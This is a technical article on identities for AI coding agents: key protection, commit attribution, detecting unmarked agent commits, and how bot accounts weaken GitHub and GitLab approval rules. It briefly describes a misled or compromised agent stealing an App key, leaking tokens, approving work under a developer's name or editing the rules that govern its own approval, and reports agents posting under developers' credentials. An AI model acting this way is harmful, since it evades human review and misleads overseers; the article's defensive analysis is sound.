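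*Agent Identity for Git Commits* has the same weakness. Poehnelt concedes that the proper approach is an isolated environment without access to real credentials, but jokes that nobody has time for it. A separate operating-system user provides much of that protection with less work. If the agent runs as `agent` and Dana hasn't copied any of her credentials to that account, a command run without the bot's token fails, and the agent can't retry it with her login.

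### Keeping the private key from the agent

The App's private key also needs protection from the agent. emlautarom1 recommends `chmod 600`, but his agent runs the script that reads the key, so the agent can read it.

An attacker who misleads the agent, or who gets a malicious package into the project, could copy the key to another computer. Each token would expire after an hour, but the attacker could keep creating new ones for every installation of the App, with all of its permissions, until Dana noticed and deleted the key from GitHub. CNOE's *GitHub App Authentication for the GitHub Agent* (2026), which describes an agent project's move from personal tokens to an App, lists the personal tokens as lasting 30 to 90 days and the private key as never expiring. An App whose key the agent can read may therefore be more dangerous than a machine user with a short-lived token.

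GitHub calls the private key "the single most valuable secret" an App has, and tells developers never to ship the key with an App that runs on a user's device. That rule is mainly for software that strangers install, but a coding agent on Dana's laptop poses a similar problem because it acts on text that strangers wrote.

With a separate user, Dana can keep the key in her closed home folder, run the script as herself and pass on only the token:

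```
gh-agent-auth dana |
  sudo -u agent sh -c 'umask 077; cat > /home/agent/.github-token'
```

The agent reads the token from that file when it needs to push. It cannot read the key or the tokens the script stores in `/tmp`, because both belong to Dana's user. An attacker who controls the agent gets a token that stops working within the hour. With a machine user, the agent has to hold the long-lived credential.

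Dana has to keep replacing the token, but a timer can do this for her. The script reuses a stored token until it is 55 minutes old, so the one she passes on may have only five minutes left, and the timer should run every few minutes. She should keep the script outside any folder that the agent can write to, because she runs it with access to the key. She should also delete the copy of the key that her browser probably saved in Downloads, since Codex's sandbox users can read that folder by default on Windows.

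A company can move the key off developers' machines. Wilcox (2026) complains that many tutorials tell people to download the key and store it in an environment variable, which leaves it in memory on servers and laptops. GitHub suggests a key vault, a service that stores a key and signs data with it but never releases it. The Python library described on PyPI's *HashiCorp Vault for GitHub Apps* page uses Vault to sign the JWT, which the library exchanges for a token.

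A vault prevents theft of the key, but any program with permission to request signatures can still have a JWT signed and exchange it for a token with all the App's permissions. A separate token issuer should therefore hold that permission instead of the agent, and give the agent only the finished token. Chinmina, one such issuer, can keep the App's key in Amazon's key service, with a policy that lets Chinmina's process sign with it. The issuer must not pass on the JWT, because for up to ten minutes anyone who has it can request tokens for any of the App's installations. The issuer also has to decide which repositories each agent may access, or a misled agent could ask for all of them.

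The agent can still leak the token it receives. The Nx script tried to upload stolen secrets by creating a repository under the victim's own account. This would probably have failed if the script had found only an installation token for the invoice repository, because an installation token doesn't act for a user. But an attacker who expected such a token could push the secrets to a branch of the invoice repository, where everyone could read them if the repository was public.

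## How well do commit records show what an agent wrote?

A commit that names an agent is usually good evidence that the agent worked on it. But many agents leave no mark and others let the user remove theirs, so a commit that names only a person is much weaker evidence that the person wrote it. If Dana makes `dana-agent[bot]` the author of her agent's commits, readers can identify them from then on, but her earlier history stays unclear.

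### Where the agent's name appears

Suppose Dana's agent fixes a rounding error in `invoice.py`. The agent's name can appear in several places in the commit record, or in none. One of these places is a trailer, a structured line at the end of the commit message.

| Form | What a reader sees | Agents that researchers have found using it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent as author | `Author: dana-agent[bot]` | Copilot cloud agent, Devin, Google's Jules, Cursor's agent |
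| Agent as co-author | Dana as author, with a trailer such as `Co-authored-by: Claude` | Claude Code |
| Suffix on the person's name | `Author: Dana (aider)` | Aider, an open-source terminal agent |
| Pull request only | Dana as author of the commit, while the pull request identifies the agent | Codex |
| Nothing | Dana as author | Any agent whose mark is switched off, and many assistants built into editors |

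Copilot cloud agent, called Copilot coding agent until early 2026, is GitHub's hosted coding agent. Its commits name Copilot as the author and normally list the person who requested the work as co-author. Claude Code's commits instead name the developer as the author and Claude as the co-author.

Users can change several of these defaults. According to *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and Cursor lets users and administrators turn off its commit trailer. Microsoft changed VS Code's default for naming Copilot as co-author in three consecutive releases. A list of defaults therefore goes out of date quickly. Dana can check her version by having the agent make one commit and running `git log -1 --format=fuller --show-signature`, which prints the author, the committer, the message and the result of any signature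 check.

Attribution in a pull request's text stays on the forge, so someone who only clones the repository doesn't see it. A trailer is part of the commit message, so clones include it, but anyone who rewrites the message can delete it. A suffix changes the name but not Dana's email address, so GitHub still links the commit to her profile. Some projects and forges have their own conventions, such as the Linux kernel's `Assisted-by` trailer and GitLab's rule for filling the author and committer fields.

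### What a signature adds

Git computes a signature over the whole commit, including the author, the committer, the message and a fingerprint of the files. If any of these are changed later, the commit has no valid signature until someone signs it again. GitHub marks a commit "Verified" if the signature matches a key on an account and the committer's email address belongs to that account.

Readers can identify the author of an unsigned commit only from its text. A 2025 demonstration produced a commit falsely attributed to Copilot. This requires only the agent's email address, which is visible in its public commits. A person could use the same method to blame an agent for a change they made themselves.

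GitHub's agent did not sign its commits at first, so it could not work in repositories that accept only signed ones. In November 2025, GitHub made it possible to exempt the agent from that rule, but its commits still had no signature for a reader to check. In March 2026, GitHub added links from the agent's commits to its session logs, and in April 2026 the agent began to sign its commits.

The session log is probably more useful to a reviewer than the signature, since it can show what the agent was asked to do and which commands it ran. But it helps only people who can open it, and they should check that it contains the change, because anyone can copy a link to the log into another commit.

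A valid signature, shown as "Verified", means that someone or something with access to the key signed that exact commit. It doesn't establish who wrote the code. An agent running as `dana` could have signed it with Dana's key, or Dana could have signed code she pasted from a chat window.

GitHub checks a commit's signature against the committer, who may not be the author. If Dana put Copilot's name and email address in the author field but remained the committer and signed with her own key, the signature would pass. GitHub marks such a commit "Partially verified" only if the named author has turned on the vigilant mode setting.

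When someone squash-merges a pull request on GitHub's website, GitHub combines its commits into a new one and signs it with GitHub's own key. The original commits' signatures don't carry over, so the "Verified" label on the new commit confirms only that GitHub created it.

How Dana's agent can sign commits depends on its type of account. A machine user can register a signing key. A GitHub App can't, but GitHub signs a commit for the App if the App creates it through GitHub's API and leaves the author and committer details to GitHub. If the agent runs `git commit` and pushes with an installation token, GitHub doesn't sign the commit. Dana may therefore need to choose between the normal git workflow and a verified bot commit, or use a machine user to have both.

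### A project whose commits all came from agents

Researchers rarely know how many commits in a repository came from agents, so they usually can't tell what share the marks in commit records reveal. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe an exception in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*. Their project translated part of a long proof in quantum complexity theory into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. They report that language-model sessions generated all 126,367 lines of the library and all 2,778 commits in its history.

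The team then checked how much of this work the commit records showed. They grouped the different names each author had used, and searched the author fields and co-author trailers for agents:

| What the record shows | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An agent-named account as author | 464 | 16.7% |
| A person as author and an agent in a trailer | 324 | 11.7% |
| A person as author and no agent in a trailer | 1,990 | 71.6% |

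Only 788 commits, or 28.4%, were marked as an agent's work. Anyone relying on these marks would have credited people with most of the library, although the team says people wrote none of its code. Part of the reason is that early sessions, like Dana's at first, ran in developers' terminals, inherited the machines' default git credentials and added no trailers. The team set up bot identities and trailers later.

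The team says models made every commit, but an outsider could not confirm this from the git history. Still, the explanation is easy to believe, and the share of marked commits is close to the roughly one-third that Manji found at Bashi AI.

The same problem affected the project's code reviews. Bot accounts opened all 6,426 threads of comments on particular lines of code. Of the 790 replies, 782 appeared under people's accounts, but Lu and colleagues report that agents posted those too, using the developers' GitHub credentials.

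Missing marks can also disrupt automation that relies on them. To prevent endless repairs, the project stopped its automatic repair agents after five consecutive commits with a label such as `[claude-review-fix]` in the subject line. Any commit without a label reset the count, so a repair agent that left out the label could have continued past the limit.

### Marks across public repositories

A commit search can badly undercount a popular agent, as OpenAI's Codex shows. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) studied later fixes to 6,774 merged pull requests from five agents. They classified each commit by its author's login and its message, but had to leave Codex out of that part of the analysis because its commits appeared under the developer's GitHub login and fewer than 2% had any marker of the agent. Codex produced 2,834 of the pull requests, more than any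 other agent in the sample. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the 2% figure may not reflect what Codex does by default now.

Khosravani and Mockus made the largest count so far in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026). They searched World of Code, an archive that indexes more than 180 million git repositories, for four types of trace, and checked 495 results by hand to see how often each type of match was right. The table gives their results for the April 2026 snapshot.

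| Trace | Example | Correct matches in the hand-checked sample |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | An exact match on the agent's email address | 100% of 92 |
| Text in the commit message | `Co-authored-by: Claude` | 90.5% of 95 |
| Agent's name in the author field | `(aider)` after a developer's name | 86.8% of 38 |
| Configuration file | `CLAUDE.md` in the project | 92.0% of 50 |

Searching for bot accounts gave the most reliable matches but found very little of Claude Code's work. In the October 2025 snapshot, a search for Anthropic's bot address found 28,154 commits, or 3.3% of the 850,157 found when the search also included identifying text in commit messages. Even the larger number is a minimum, since it excludes commits from which users had removed that text.

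Searching for names can also produce false matches, because some human authors are called Claude. In the October 2025 snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus checked eight commits found by searching for "Claude" as the author's display name, and all eight were false matches.

A configuration file shows that someone prepared a project for an agent, but not which commits the agent wrote. Of 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file in April 2026, 63.6% had at least one commit that named Claude as the author or in the commit message. In the others, people may have used Claude without any commit naming it, or may have added the file and never used Claude.

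Results also depend on whether researchers count commits or pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commit count with AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub. AIDev contained 814,522 Codex pull requests, while the commit search found 843 Codex commits. For Claude Code, AIDev contained 5,137 pull requests, while the search found 850,157 commits. They attribute much of the difference to workflow. Codex's work usually arrived through squashed pull requests, and squashing removed the agent's name from the commit record, while Claude Code left its name in ordinary commits.

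A company that counts its agents' work from bot accounts or pull requests alone could therefore conclude that a heavily used agent is hardly used. It would do better to combine the sources and report the total as a minimum.

### Recognizing agents by their writing

Some researchers have tried to identify agents' work after removing the marks that label it. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) has the most encouraging results. It used pull requests from the AIDev dataset, 33,580 by five agents and 6,618 labelled as human. Ghaleb removed agents' names, trailers, links to the tools and standard templates, then trained a program to distinguish the agents' pull requests from the human ones using the remaining text, the code changes and features such as the number of commits.

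On samples with equal numbers of pull requests from agents and people, the program achieved an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged pull requests that are agents' work, with recall, the share of agents' pull requests that the program finds, and a perfect score is 1. With only the title and description, the program scored 0.85. To check that it wasn't just recognizing projects, Ghaleb limited the test to repositories that contained both kinds of pull request and that the program had not seen in training. The text-only version still scored 0.81.

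The program relied mainly on how agents describe changes. It scored only 0.65 when it used the code alone. In AIDev, Copilot began 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", and Claude Code wrote long commit messages with a summary and bullet points.

Ghaleb also found mistakes in the labels. Of the 6,618 pull requests labeled human, 334 (5.0%) contained explicit evidence of an agent, such as a co-author trailer or a link to a session. The program was not given that evidence, yet it ranked many of these pull requests as likely agent work. Of the pull requests labeled human that it gave a probability above 0.9 of being agent work, 39.1% contained such evidence. The program had evidently learned some real features of agents' writing, and some of the other pull requests labeled human that it flagged may have been unmarked agent work.

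Identifying a particular agent was harder. A version that used the pull request's text and commit messages scored 0.717 for Claude Code with all the marks in place and 0.446 without them. AIDev had found Claude Code's pull requests by their trailers, so a test that leaves the trailers in partly measures whether a program can detect those trailers.

### Why a good score still gives many false accusations

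Horikawa and colleagues ran a harder test on individual commits, with a realistic share made by agents (5.9% in the main test). They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established repositories and identified agents' commits by bot accounts or, for Claude Code, by its commit trailer. They left out Codex because these rules could not identify its commits. After hiding the accounts and trailers, they tested several detectors on repositories not used for training.

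The best detector compared the words in the message and the code change. Its AUC was 0.859, which means it would rank a random agent commit as more suspicious than a random human commit about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But only about 33% of the commits it flagged were written by agents (a precision of 0.332), and it caught about half of all agent commits (a recall of 0.497).

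In a batch of 1,000 commits, 59 would come from agents. The detector would find about 29 of them and miss 30. It would also flag about 59 commits labelled as human. About two-thirds of its flags would therefore be wrong, or fewer if some of the commits labelled as human were unmarked agent work.

Ghaleb's higher score doesn't contradict this. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 89% of agents' work and 89% of people's work. In a test with 500 items of each kind, its precision would be 89%. With 59 items from agents and 941 from people, it would flag about 53 of the agents' items and 104 of the people's, and its precision would again be about one in three. The two studies measured different things, but the proportion of agents' work in each test could explain most of the apparent disagreement.

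Checking only the most suspicious commits doesn't help much either. When Horikawa and colleagues took the 1% of commits that a detector based on measured features ranked as most suspicious, 31.6% were agents' commits, and these made up only 5.3% of all the agents' commits. A recent language model, gpt-6-sol, was no better at identifying agents' commits. With 16 labelled examples in its prompt, it reached an AUC of 0.802 on a smaller sample, but at the real proportion of agent commits, only 14.3% of the commits it flagged would be agents'.

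The detectors relied largely on message length. In the typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people's messages. When the researchers compared commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, the feature-based detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, which is close to guessing. People's commit messages have also grown longer in recent years, so the difference in length may shrink. A developer can already remove much of it by telling the agent to write one-line messages.

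Detectors also had trouble with agents they had not seen in training. When the researchers left Claude Code out of the training data, the word-based method had an AUC of only 0.524 on its commits. The feature-based method had an AUC of 0.702, but at the threshold chosen from the other agents it found just 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Performance also changed over time. A detector trained on data from June 2025 scored 0.83 for Copilot that July, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The drop coincided with a decrease in the share of Copilot commits that contained the agent's usual merge text.

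These detectors cannot replace a declared identity. They are useful for choosing which commits to look at first, and researchers can use them to look for errors in a dataset, but a score is not enough reason to reject a contribution or accuse a colleague. Horikawa and colleagues describe how the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. The pull request changed 95 files, added 8,770 lines and had no agent's signature on its commits. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The researchers could not determine from the available evidence who was right.

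A project that wants to know which commits an agent wrote has to ask contributors to disclose their use of agents. It can require a disclosure trailer and have an automated check reject commits without one, as Horikawa and colleagues suggest, but the check can't confirm that the disclosure is true. Dana can identify her own agent's commits more reliably, because she can set the agent's name outside the model's instructions and keep her signing key away from it.

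### When a person and an agent both wrote the code

Most commit records have no good way to describe shared work. Dana might ask the agent for a function, rewrite half of it and commit the result. The agent might also commit her unfinished edits along with its own. Git stores a single author for each commit, whatever happened beforehand:

| What happens | Author | Committer | What a reader can't see |
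|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edits the files and Dana commits them | Dana | Dana | The agent's part |
| Dana edits some files and the agent commits everything | dana-bot | dana-bot | Dana's part |
| The agent commits and Dana corrects it with `git commit --amend` | dana-bot | Dana | Which lines Dana changed |
| Both make commits and someone squashes them on GitHub | Usually whoever opened the pull request | GitHub | Who wrote which part |

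In the third case, git keeps the original author and records Dana as the committer. That is a useful hint, but the same combination appears if she only moves the agent's commit to another branch with a rebase. Either way, git creates a new commit without the agent's signature.

Pull requests often contain commits by both people and agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined 3,940 merged pull requests from Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. On average, 78.8% of the commits in a pull request were identifiably an agent's, and only 54.1% of the pull requests consisted entirely of such commits. For the 130 pull requests from Claude Code, the figures were 57.1% and 40.0%. The researchers counted any unmarked agent commit as human, so people's real share was probably smaller. In 4,900 pull requests labelled as human, an average of 0.9% of the commits were marked as an agent's.

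A co-author trailer names both parties but doesn't show how much each wrote. Claude could have written the whole change or a single test. Khosravani and Mockus checked 146 genuine message marks by hand and judged that only 7 belonged to commits that a person had written with an agent named as co-author. They based this on the commit messages and the projects' addresses, which could hardly show who had typed or corrected the code, so the low figure is weak evidence that mixed commits are rare.

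Giving the agent its own name in the author field works well if one party wrote the whole commit. Readers can filter the history by author, and `git blame`, which shows the last commit to change each line, displays the agent's name beside the lines it changed. The author field doesn't record who requested the change, which model wrote it, how much of it a person read, or whether someone dictated the solution in detail. If the agent reformats a file that Dana wrote, `git blame` may attribute her code to the agent.

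Dana can keep the record clearer by having the agent commit before she edits its work, then committing her corrections separately under her own name. The two commits show who changed what, as long as nobody squashes them. If her team always squashes pull requests, she should make sure the squashed commit's message keeps a trailer for the agent. Anyone who needs the detail later can look at the pull request, if it still exists.

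### Credit in release notes

The choice of identity also affects who gets public credit. GitHub can generate release notes that list each merged pull request with the account that opened it. Pull requests that Dana's agent opens with her token are listed under her account, but those it opens through the App are listed under `dana-agent[bot]`, even if she found the bug, designed the fix and spent an afternoon correcting the result.

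Some projects compile their credits with `git shortlog`, which by default counts each commit's author. They can include co-authors as well:

```
git shortlog -ns --group=author --group=trailer:co-authored-by
```

This would credit Dana for a commit by her bot if the message named her as co-author. It would also list Claude as a contributor wherever Claude Code had left its usual trailer. The setting that excludes an author from GitHub's generated release notes also leaves out that author's pull requests. If Dana excludes `dana-agent[bot]`, her users won't learn from the notes that the rounding error has been fixed.

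## Who may certify and approve a change that an agent made?

A team that requires a second person to approve every change can lose that protection when a developer gives her agent its own GitHub account. Such rules are based on separation of duties, the principle that whoever makes a change may not be the only person to approve it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) applies this principle to code review by advising that repositories prevent people from approving their own pull requests.

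Suppose Dana's company follows this advice for the invoice repository. Each pull request needs one approval, and GitHub doesn't let the author give it. Dana tells her agent to change how the program rounds totals, and the agent opens a pull request as `dana-agent[bot]`. Dana approves and merges it. GitHub records an author and a different approver, as the rule requires, but Dana is the only person involved.

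### Two accounts, one person

GitHub's check compares accounts, not the people who control them. The engineering blog of the online marketplace Mercari (2024) describes the same sequence as an attack. An attacker, Mallory, uses a GitHub Actions workflow (an automated job that GitHub runs) to add code and open a pull request, then approves the request herself. A team can prevent this by switching off the setting "Allow GitHub Actions to create and approve pull requests", which stops the account `github-actions` from doing either. The setting covers only that account, so it doesn't affect an App or machine user that Dana made herself.

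This check also blocks people who want one automation to approve another's work. In the forum thread *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a Cursor customer wanted one automation to approve pull requests that another had opened. GitHub blocked the approval because both ran as `cursor[bot]`. Cursor's staff suggested that the customer connect his personal GitHub account, so that the first automation's pull requests would appear under his name and `cursor[bot]` could approve them. The pull requests would then have a different author and approver on GitHub, although automations had done all the work and perhaps nobody had read the code.

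According to GitHub, teams can add a stricter rule that requires someone other than the person who made the most recent push to approve that push. The table shows how the two rules apply to Dana and her accounts. The machine user `dana-bot` has write access, which an account needs for its approval to count.

| Who opens the pull request | Who pushes last | Who tries to approve | One approval required | Latest-push rule added |
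|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Dana | Dana | Blocked | Blocked |
| `dana-agent[bot]` | `dana-agent[bot]` | Dana | Allowed | Allowed |
| `dana-agent[bot]` | Dana | Dana | Allowed | Blocked |
| Dana | Dana | `dana-bot` | Allowed | Allowed |

Of the table's rows, the latest-push rule helps only in the third, where Dana has corrected the agent's branch herself. The second row, where it doesn't help, is the ordinary case. The rule also catches an agent that opens the pull request as a bot but pushes with Dana's key. It affects honest reviewers too. The blog post *What's GitHub's new require approval of the most recent push policy* explains that a reviewer who applies a suggested edit to the branch then has to find another person to approve it.

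A third setting dismisses an approval when someone pushes new code. It is useful with agents, which often push again within minutes of a comment. Without it, a colleague could approve one version and Dana could merge another. But if Dana is the only reviewer, she can approve the new version too.

### Bringing in a second person

The most direct remedy is to require two approvals. Dana can give one on her bot's pull request, but a colleague has to give the other. But every pull request a person opens then needs two reviewers as well.

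Charlie Labs, which makes a coding agent called Charlie, recommends requiring one approval from a GitHub team that contains only people. This ensures that a person, rather than Dana's machine user, approves the change, but if Dana belongs to the team, she can approve her own bot's work. The company would have to require two approvals from the team to ensure that a second person approves it. GitHub offers this kind of rule only for repositories that belong to an organization.

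Even a team of humans gives no protection if agents can use their accounts. If Dana's agent had her token as well as its own, it could open a pull request as the bot and approve it as Dana. An agent with administrator rights, or with permission to bypass the rules, wouldn't need approval.

Dana can avoid most of this by having the agent push its branch as `dana-agent[bot]` and opening the pull request herself. GitHub then treats her as the author and blocks her from approving it, while the commits are still attributed to the agent. The team can keep its one-approval rule, and its members don't need to know which bot belongs to whom.

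The agent could also open the pull request with a user access token, which should make Dana the author. But a token that can write to pull requests can also submit reviews, so a misled agent might approve a colleague's work in her name. Dana can avoid that risk by opening the pull request herself, which takes a few seconds.

### Copilot cloud agent and the person who asked

GitHub has a special rule for its own hosted agent, Copilot cloud agent. If a repository requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count the approval of the person who asked the agent for the pull request, even though Copilot appears as the author. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells that person to find another reviewer.

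Copilot cannot supply the missing approval either. According to GitHub, it can't approve or merge a pull request or mark its own drafts as ready for review, so a person must do these things. If a repository requires no approvals, though, the requester can merge Copilot's work without anyone else's approval, just as she could merge her own.

GitHub can enforce the rule for Copilot because it receives the request for the work, and it accepts such requests only from people with write access to the repository. Dana types her requests to her own agent in a terminal, so GitHub receives only the resulting push. GitHub could look up who registered the App, but that wouldn't identify who made the request when many developers share a company's App. GitHub documents the rule only for Copilot, so a team that uses its own bots has to get the same effect with other rules.

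An automation can also start Copilot on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a new issue. GitHub attributes the resulting code and pull request to the person who created the automation, and that person can't approve them. Suppose Dana creates an automation that fixes reported bugs, and her colleague Sam reports one. The pull request counts as Dana's, so Sam may approve it, even though his report helped determine what the agent did. That seems acceptable, since two people were involved, but Sam is a less independent reviewer than someone who had nothing to do with the request.

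### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab's composite identity names both the agent and the human in a single token. GitLab (2025) introduced it in January 2025 for an integration with Amazon's coding agent. It now applies to most agents and flows (predefined agent tasks) on GitLab's own agent platform, but not to the platform's chat in the browser or editor.

The agent acts under a service account, a non-human account that cannot sign in. GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a guide for GitLab's developers, describes the agent's token as an ordinary OAuth access token owned by the service account, except that its scopes, which normally define what a token may do, also include the ID number of the human who made the request, for example `user:123`. An administrator has to set the service account to enforce composite identity. GitLab then refuses the account's requests if there is no link to a human,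 except for the scheduled runs described below.

Suppose Dana's company uses GitLab and she starts a flow to fix the invoice test. GitLab checks each of the agent's requests twice, once against the service account's access and once against hers, and allows the request only if both pass:

- If the service account belongs to the payroll project and Dana doesn't, the agent can't read that project for her.
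- If Dana can read a confidential issue and the service account can't, the agent can't read it either.
- If Dana has the powerful Maintainer role and the service account has the lesser Developer role, the agent works as a Developer.

This prevents the confused-deputy problem that a company's shared GitHub App can have, but access can still be wider than the task needs. According to GitLab's user documentation page *Composite identity*, a flow can reach every project that both the human and the service account can reach, including projects where the human has never used the flow. If the human is an administrator who can see everything, only the service account's memberships limit the flow's access.

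A GitHub App's user access token sets a similar double limit. The main difference is in the records, where GitLab gives the two principals different places:

| Record | Who appears there | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the merge request, GitLab's term for a pull request | Dana | By default, she can't approve it |
| Git committer | Dana | She can't approve it if the project also excludes committers |
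| Git author | The service account | The history shows that an agent generated the change |
| Audit event, from GitLab 19.3 | The service account, "on behalf of" Dana | Administrators can find both |

GitLab makes Dana the author of the merge request to preserve separation of duties. If the service account were the author, she could approve the agent's work, as she did with her bot on GitHub. GitLab mentions SOC 2, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP, which typically forbid one person from both writing a change and approving it for production. In its user guidance, GitLab justifies the choice by arguing that, for compliance, prompting an AI system "is equivalent to writing the code yourself".

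Treating the person who requested a change as its author is a sound basis for an approval rule. She tends to look for what she asked for, and may miss the same things in review that she missed when writing the prompt. But it doesn't accurately describe who wrote the code, and GitLab still records the service account as the git author.

The committer field matters when Dana isn't the author of the merge request. Suppose Sam opened it and Dana has her agent push a fix to his branch. GitLab's ban on approving one's own merge request applies to Sam, so Dana could approve a change that her agent made. Her name in the committer field prevents this if the project bars committers from approving. That setting is optional, and a company that relies on composite identity for compliance should turn it on.

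A gap may remain even then if an agent commits through GitLab's API instead of the git command. GitLab may sign the commit and replace the committer with its own identity. In that case, the approval filter uses the git author's email address. If the author is the service account, the filter will not exclude Dana.

In an ordinary repository, a commit that lists a bot as author and Dana as committer suggests that she amended or moved the agent's commit. Because GitLab fills in these fields differently, the same names can appear there on a commit she has never seen.

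### Scheduled runs and names in the activity feed

Composite identity requires a human requester, and a scheduled automation doesn't have one. GitLab runs scheduled flows under a dedicated service account, whose role is the only limit on what the flow can do. The service account is both the author and the committer of the flow's commits.

Someone writes the prompt and chooses the schedule for a scheduled GitLab flow. GitLab's rule for human requests does not apply to that person, so she may be able to approve the result alone. GitHub is stricter because it counts the creator of a Copilot automation as the author of its output. A GitLab team could get a similar result by having a second person approve all work from scheduled flows.

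GitLab also had trouble showing the right name. Its developers reported in *Duo Agent Platform*, an issue with screenshots from July and October 2025, that the activity feed of a merge request listed the human as the author of the agent's commits. The agent used the human's identity to authorize its git commands, and the feed took the name from that identity. The commit history took the name from the commit itself and was right. A reviewer who read only the feed would have thought that a colleague had written the code.

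The developers wanted the feed to name the agent. But GitLab has since introduced two optional settings that list the human as author of an agent's comments and of the notices that a session has started or finished. Anyone who counts agents' activity from these records needs to know which settings were on at the time.

### A maintainer who works alone

If a solo maintainer's agent works through his own account, he is the author of every pull request it opens, and GitHub won't let him approve them. Giving the agent a separate account lets him leave an ordinary review and record his approval.

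Simson Garfinkel, who maintains several open-source tools for digital forensics, gave his agent its own account because he wanted to distinguish his own code from code written by AI (*How I've Solved My Agentic Identity Problem*, 2026). His account is `@simsong`, and his agent, OpenAI's Codex, has the account `@simsong-codex`.

A user had filed a bug report entitled "a lot errors and issues", which was too vague to act on. Garfinkel had the agent examine the whole codebase instead, and it identified three urgent problems and seven less urgent ones. For each, it goes through the same steps:

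1. The agent describes the problem in a GitHub issue and writes a fix.
2. It opens a pull request from its own account and runs the program's tests.
3. It waits for GitHub Copilot to review the code, then makes the changes that Copilot recommends.
4. When the tests pass and Copilot has no more objections, the agent marks the pull request as ready.
5. Garfinkel reads the change and either merges it or objects. If he objects, the agent fixes the code or explains why it thinks he is wrong.

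He finds the pull requests "almost always perfect" and believes that having one agent review another's code catches subtle bugs. He doesn't report how many bugs Copilot caught or how many reached his users, so his account is better evidence that the workflow is practical than that the code is sound.

Like Dana in the first example, Garfinkel both directs the agent and approves its work. At Dana's company, this defeats a rule meant to ensure that a second person reviews each change. A one-person project has no such rule, and without his approval the code would go in with no recorded review. Anyone who depends on his software should treat an approval as one person's check of a program's work. Copilot's review adds a second program, which may miss some of the same problems as the first.

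### Code owners

A GitHub repository can assign reviewers to particular files through a file named `CODEOWNERS`, which lists paths and the users or teams responsible for them. A rule can require an owner to approve any change to those files. If a file has several owners, one approval is enough.

This rule can require someone other than Dana to approve the change if she doesn't own the files. If the finance team owns `invoice.py` and she isn't a member, her approval of the bot's pull request won't satisfy the rule. If she is an owner, she can still approve the change alone, and GitHub will record it as approved by the responsible person.

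According to Extra CODEOWNERS's *Why use an extra check?*, GitHub's documentation describes code owners as users or teams with write access and doesn't include GitHub App bot accounts. Users have asked to list these bots as owners in the discussion *Is it possible to add GitHub Apps Bot to CODEOWNERS?*, where one wanted to add the review bot CodeRabbit. A machine user is an ordinary account, so a team could presumably list one, but it could then approve every change to the paths it owns. GitHub also doesn't promise that a review by a third-party App counts towards the ordinary required number of approvals, so a team should test this before relying on it.

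Extra CODEOWNERS tries to give Apps a limited part in code-owner review. For example, a bot might approve changes to a lockfile, a generated list of exact dependency versions, on behalf of the platform team. An organization administrator decides which Apps may do this, and the files and owners it applies to are set separately for each repository. By default, no App can stand in for a human on changes to `CODEOWNERS` or to GitHub workflows. Without that restriction, an agent might change the rules that govern its own approval.

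The project isn't ready for important repositories. It attaches its result to a commit, so if two pull requests have the same latest commit, the second can briefly show the first one's passing result. The developers advise teams to keep GitHub's own code-owner rule on production repositories until this is fixed.

### Approvals by Copilot

Since September 2026, GitHub's Copilot code review has been able to submit an approval that counts towards the number required for merging, if an administrator turns approvals on. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes the feature, which is in public preview. Copilot code review is a separate function from Copilot cloud agent. Each of its reviews now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but the assessment alone has no effect on merging.

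Copilot's approvals are off by default. A company can forbid them everywhere or leave the decision to each organization or repository. A repository's administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve. If someone pushes new commits, GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval, and the author can request another.

If a repository requires one approval and Copilot's counts, the rule no longer guarantees that a second person reviews each change, even when a human wrote it. Dana could write a change herself, get Copilot's approval and merge it. In a workflow like Garfinkel's, Copilot could approve what Codex wrote, which would satisfy the rule before any human had read the code. A company that needs separation of duties between people should leave the feature off for program code, or also require approval from a team of humans. It could reasonably allow Copilot to approve corrections to documentation.

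### Signing off on code that an agent wrote

Some projects also ask for a legal statement from whoever submits the code. The Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) is a short text in which a contributor certifies, among other things, that she has the right to submit the work under the project's licence. She agrees to it by adding a trailer to the commit message:

```
Signed-off-by: Dana Example <dana@example.com>
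```

Anyone can type a `Signed-off-by` line, which is not a cryptographic signature. `git commit -s` adds the line automatically with the committer's name. If an agent runs this command, the certificate comes from a program when the committer is the bot, or from Dana when the committer name is hers, even though she may never have read the code. Dana should therefore leave `-s` out of the agent's instructions and add the line after her own review.

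The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to sign off on patches and states that "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The person who submits a patch must review all the generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. An agent that finds and fixes a bug may commit the fix with a description but without a sign-off. It must then leave the result for a person to review, and it must never send anything to the maintainers itself.

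These rules make it hard for a bot to be the author of a kernel patch. The kernel's `checkpatch.pl` script warns when a patch's named author has not signed off, and the documentation requires agents' fixes to pass the script's checks. Since `dana-bot` may not sign off, Dana has to become the author. After reading the commit, she can run `git commit --amend --reset-author -s`, which replaces the bot's name with hers and adds her sign-off.

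It is harder to say whether she can honestly certify the code. Under the DCO's first option, a contributor certifies that she created the work, at least in part, and has the right to submit it. But a developer can't trace which training material influenced a model's output. LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, reported in 2025 that many kernel developers were worried about the copyright status of model-generated code, and that maintainers would have to make decisions long before the courts settled it. The sign-off establishes which person has accepted responsibility, though the uncertainty remains.

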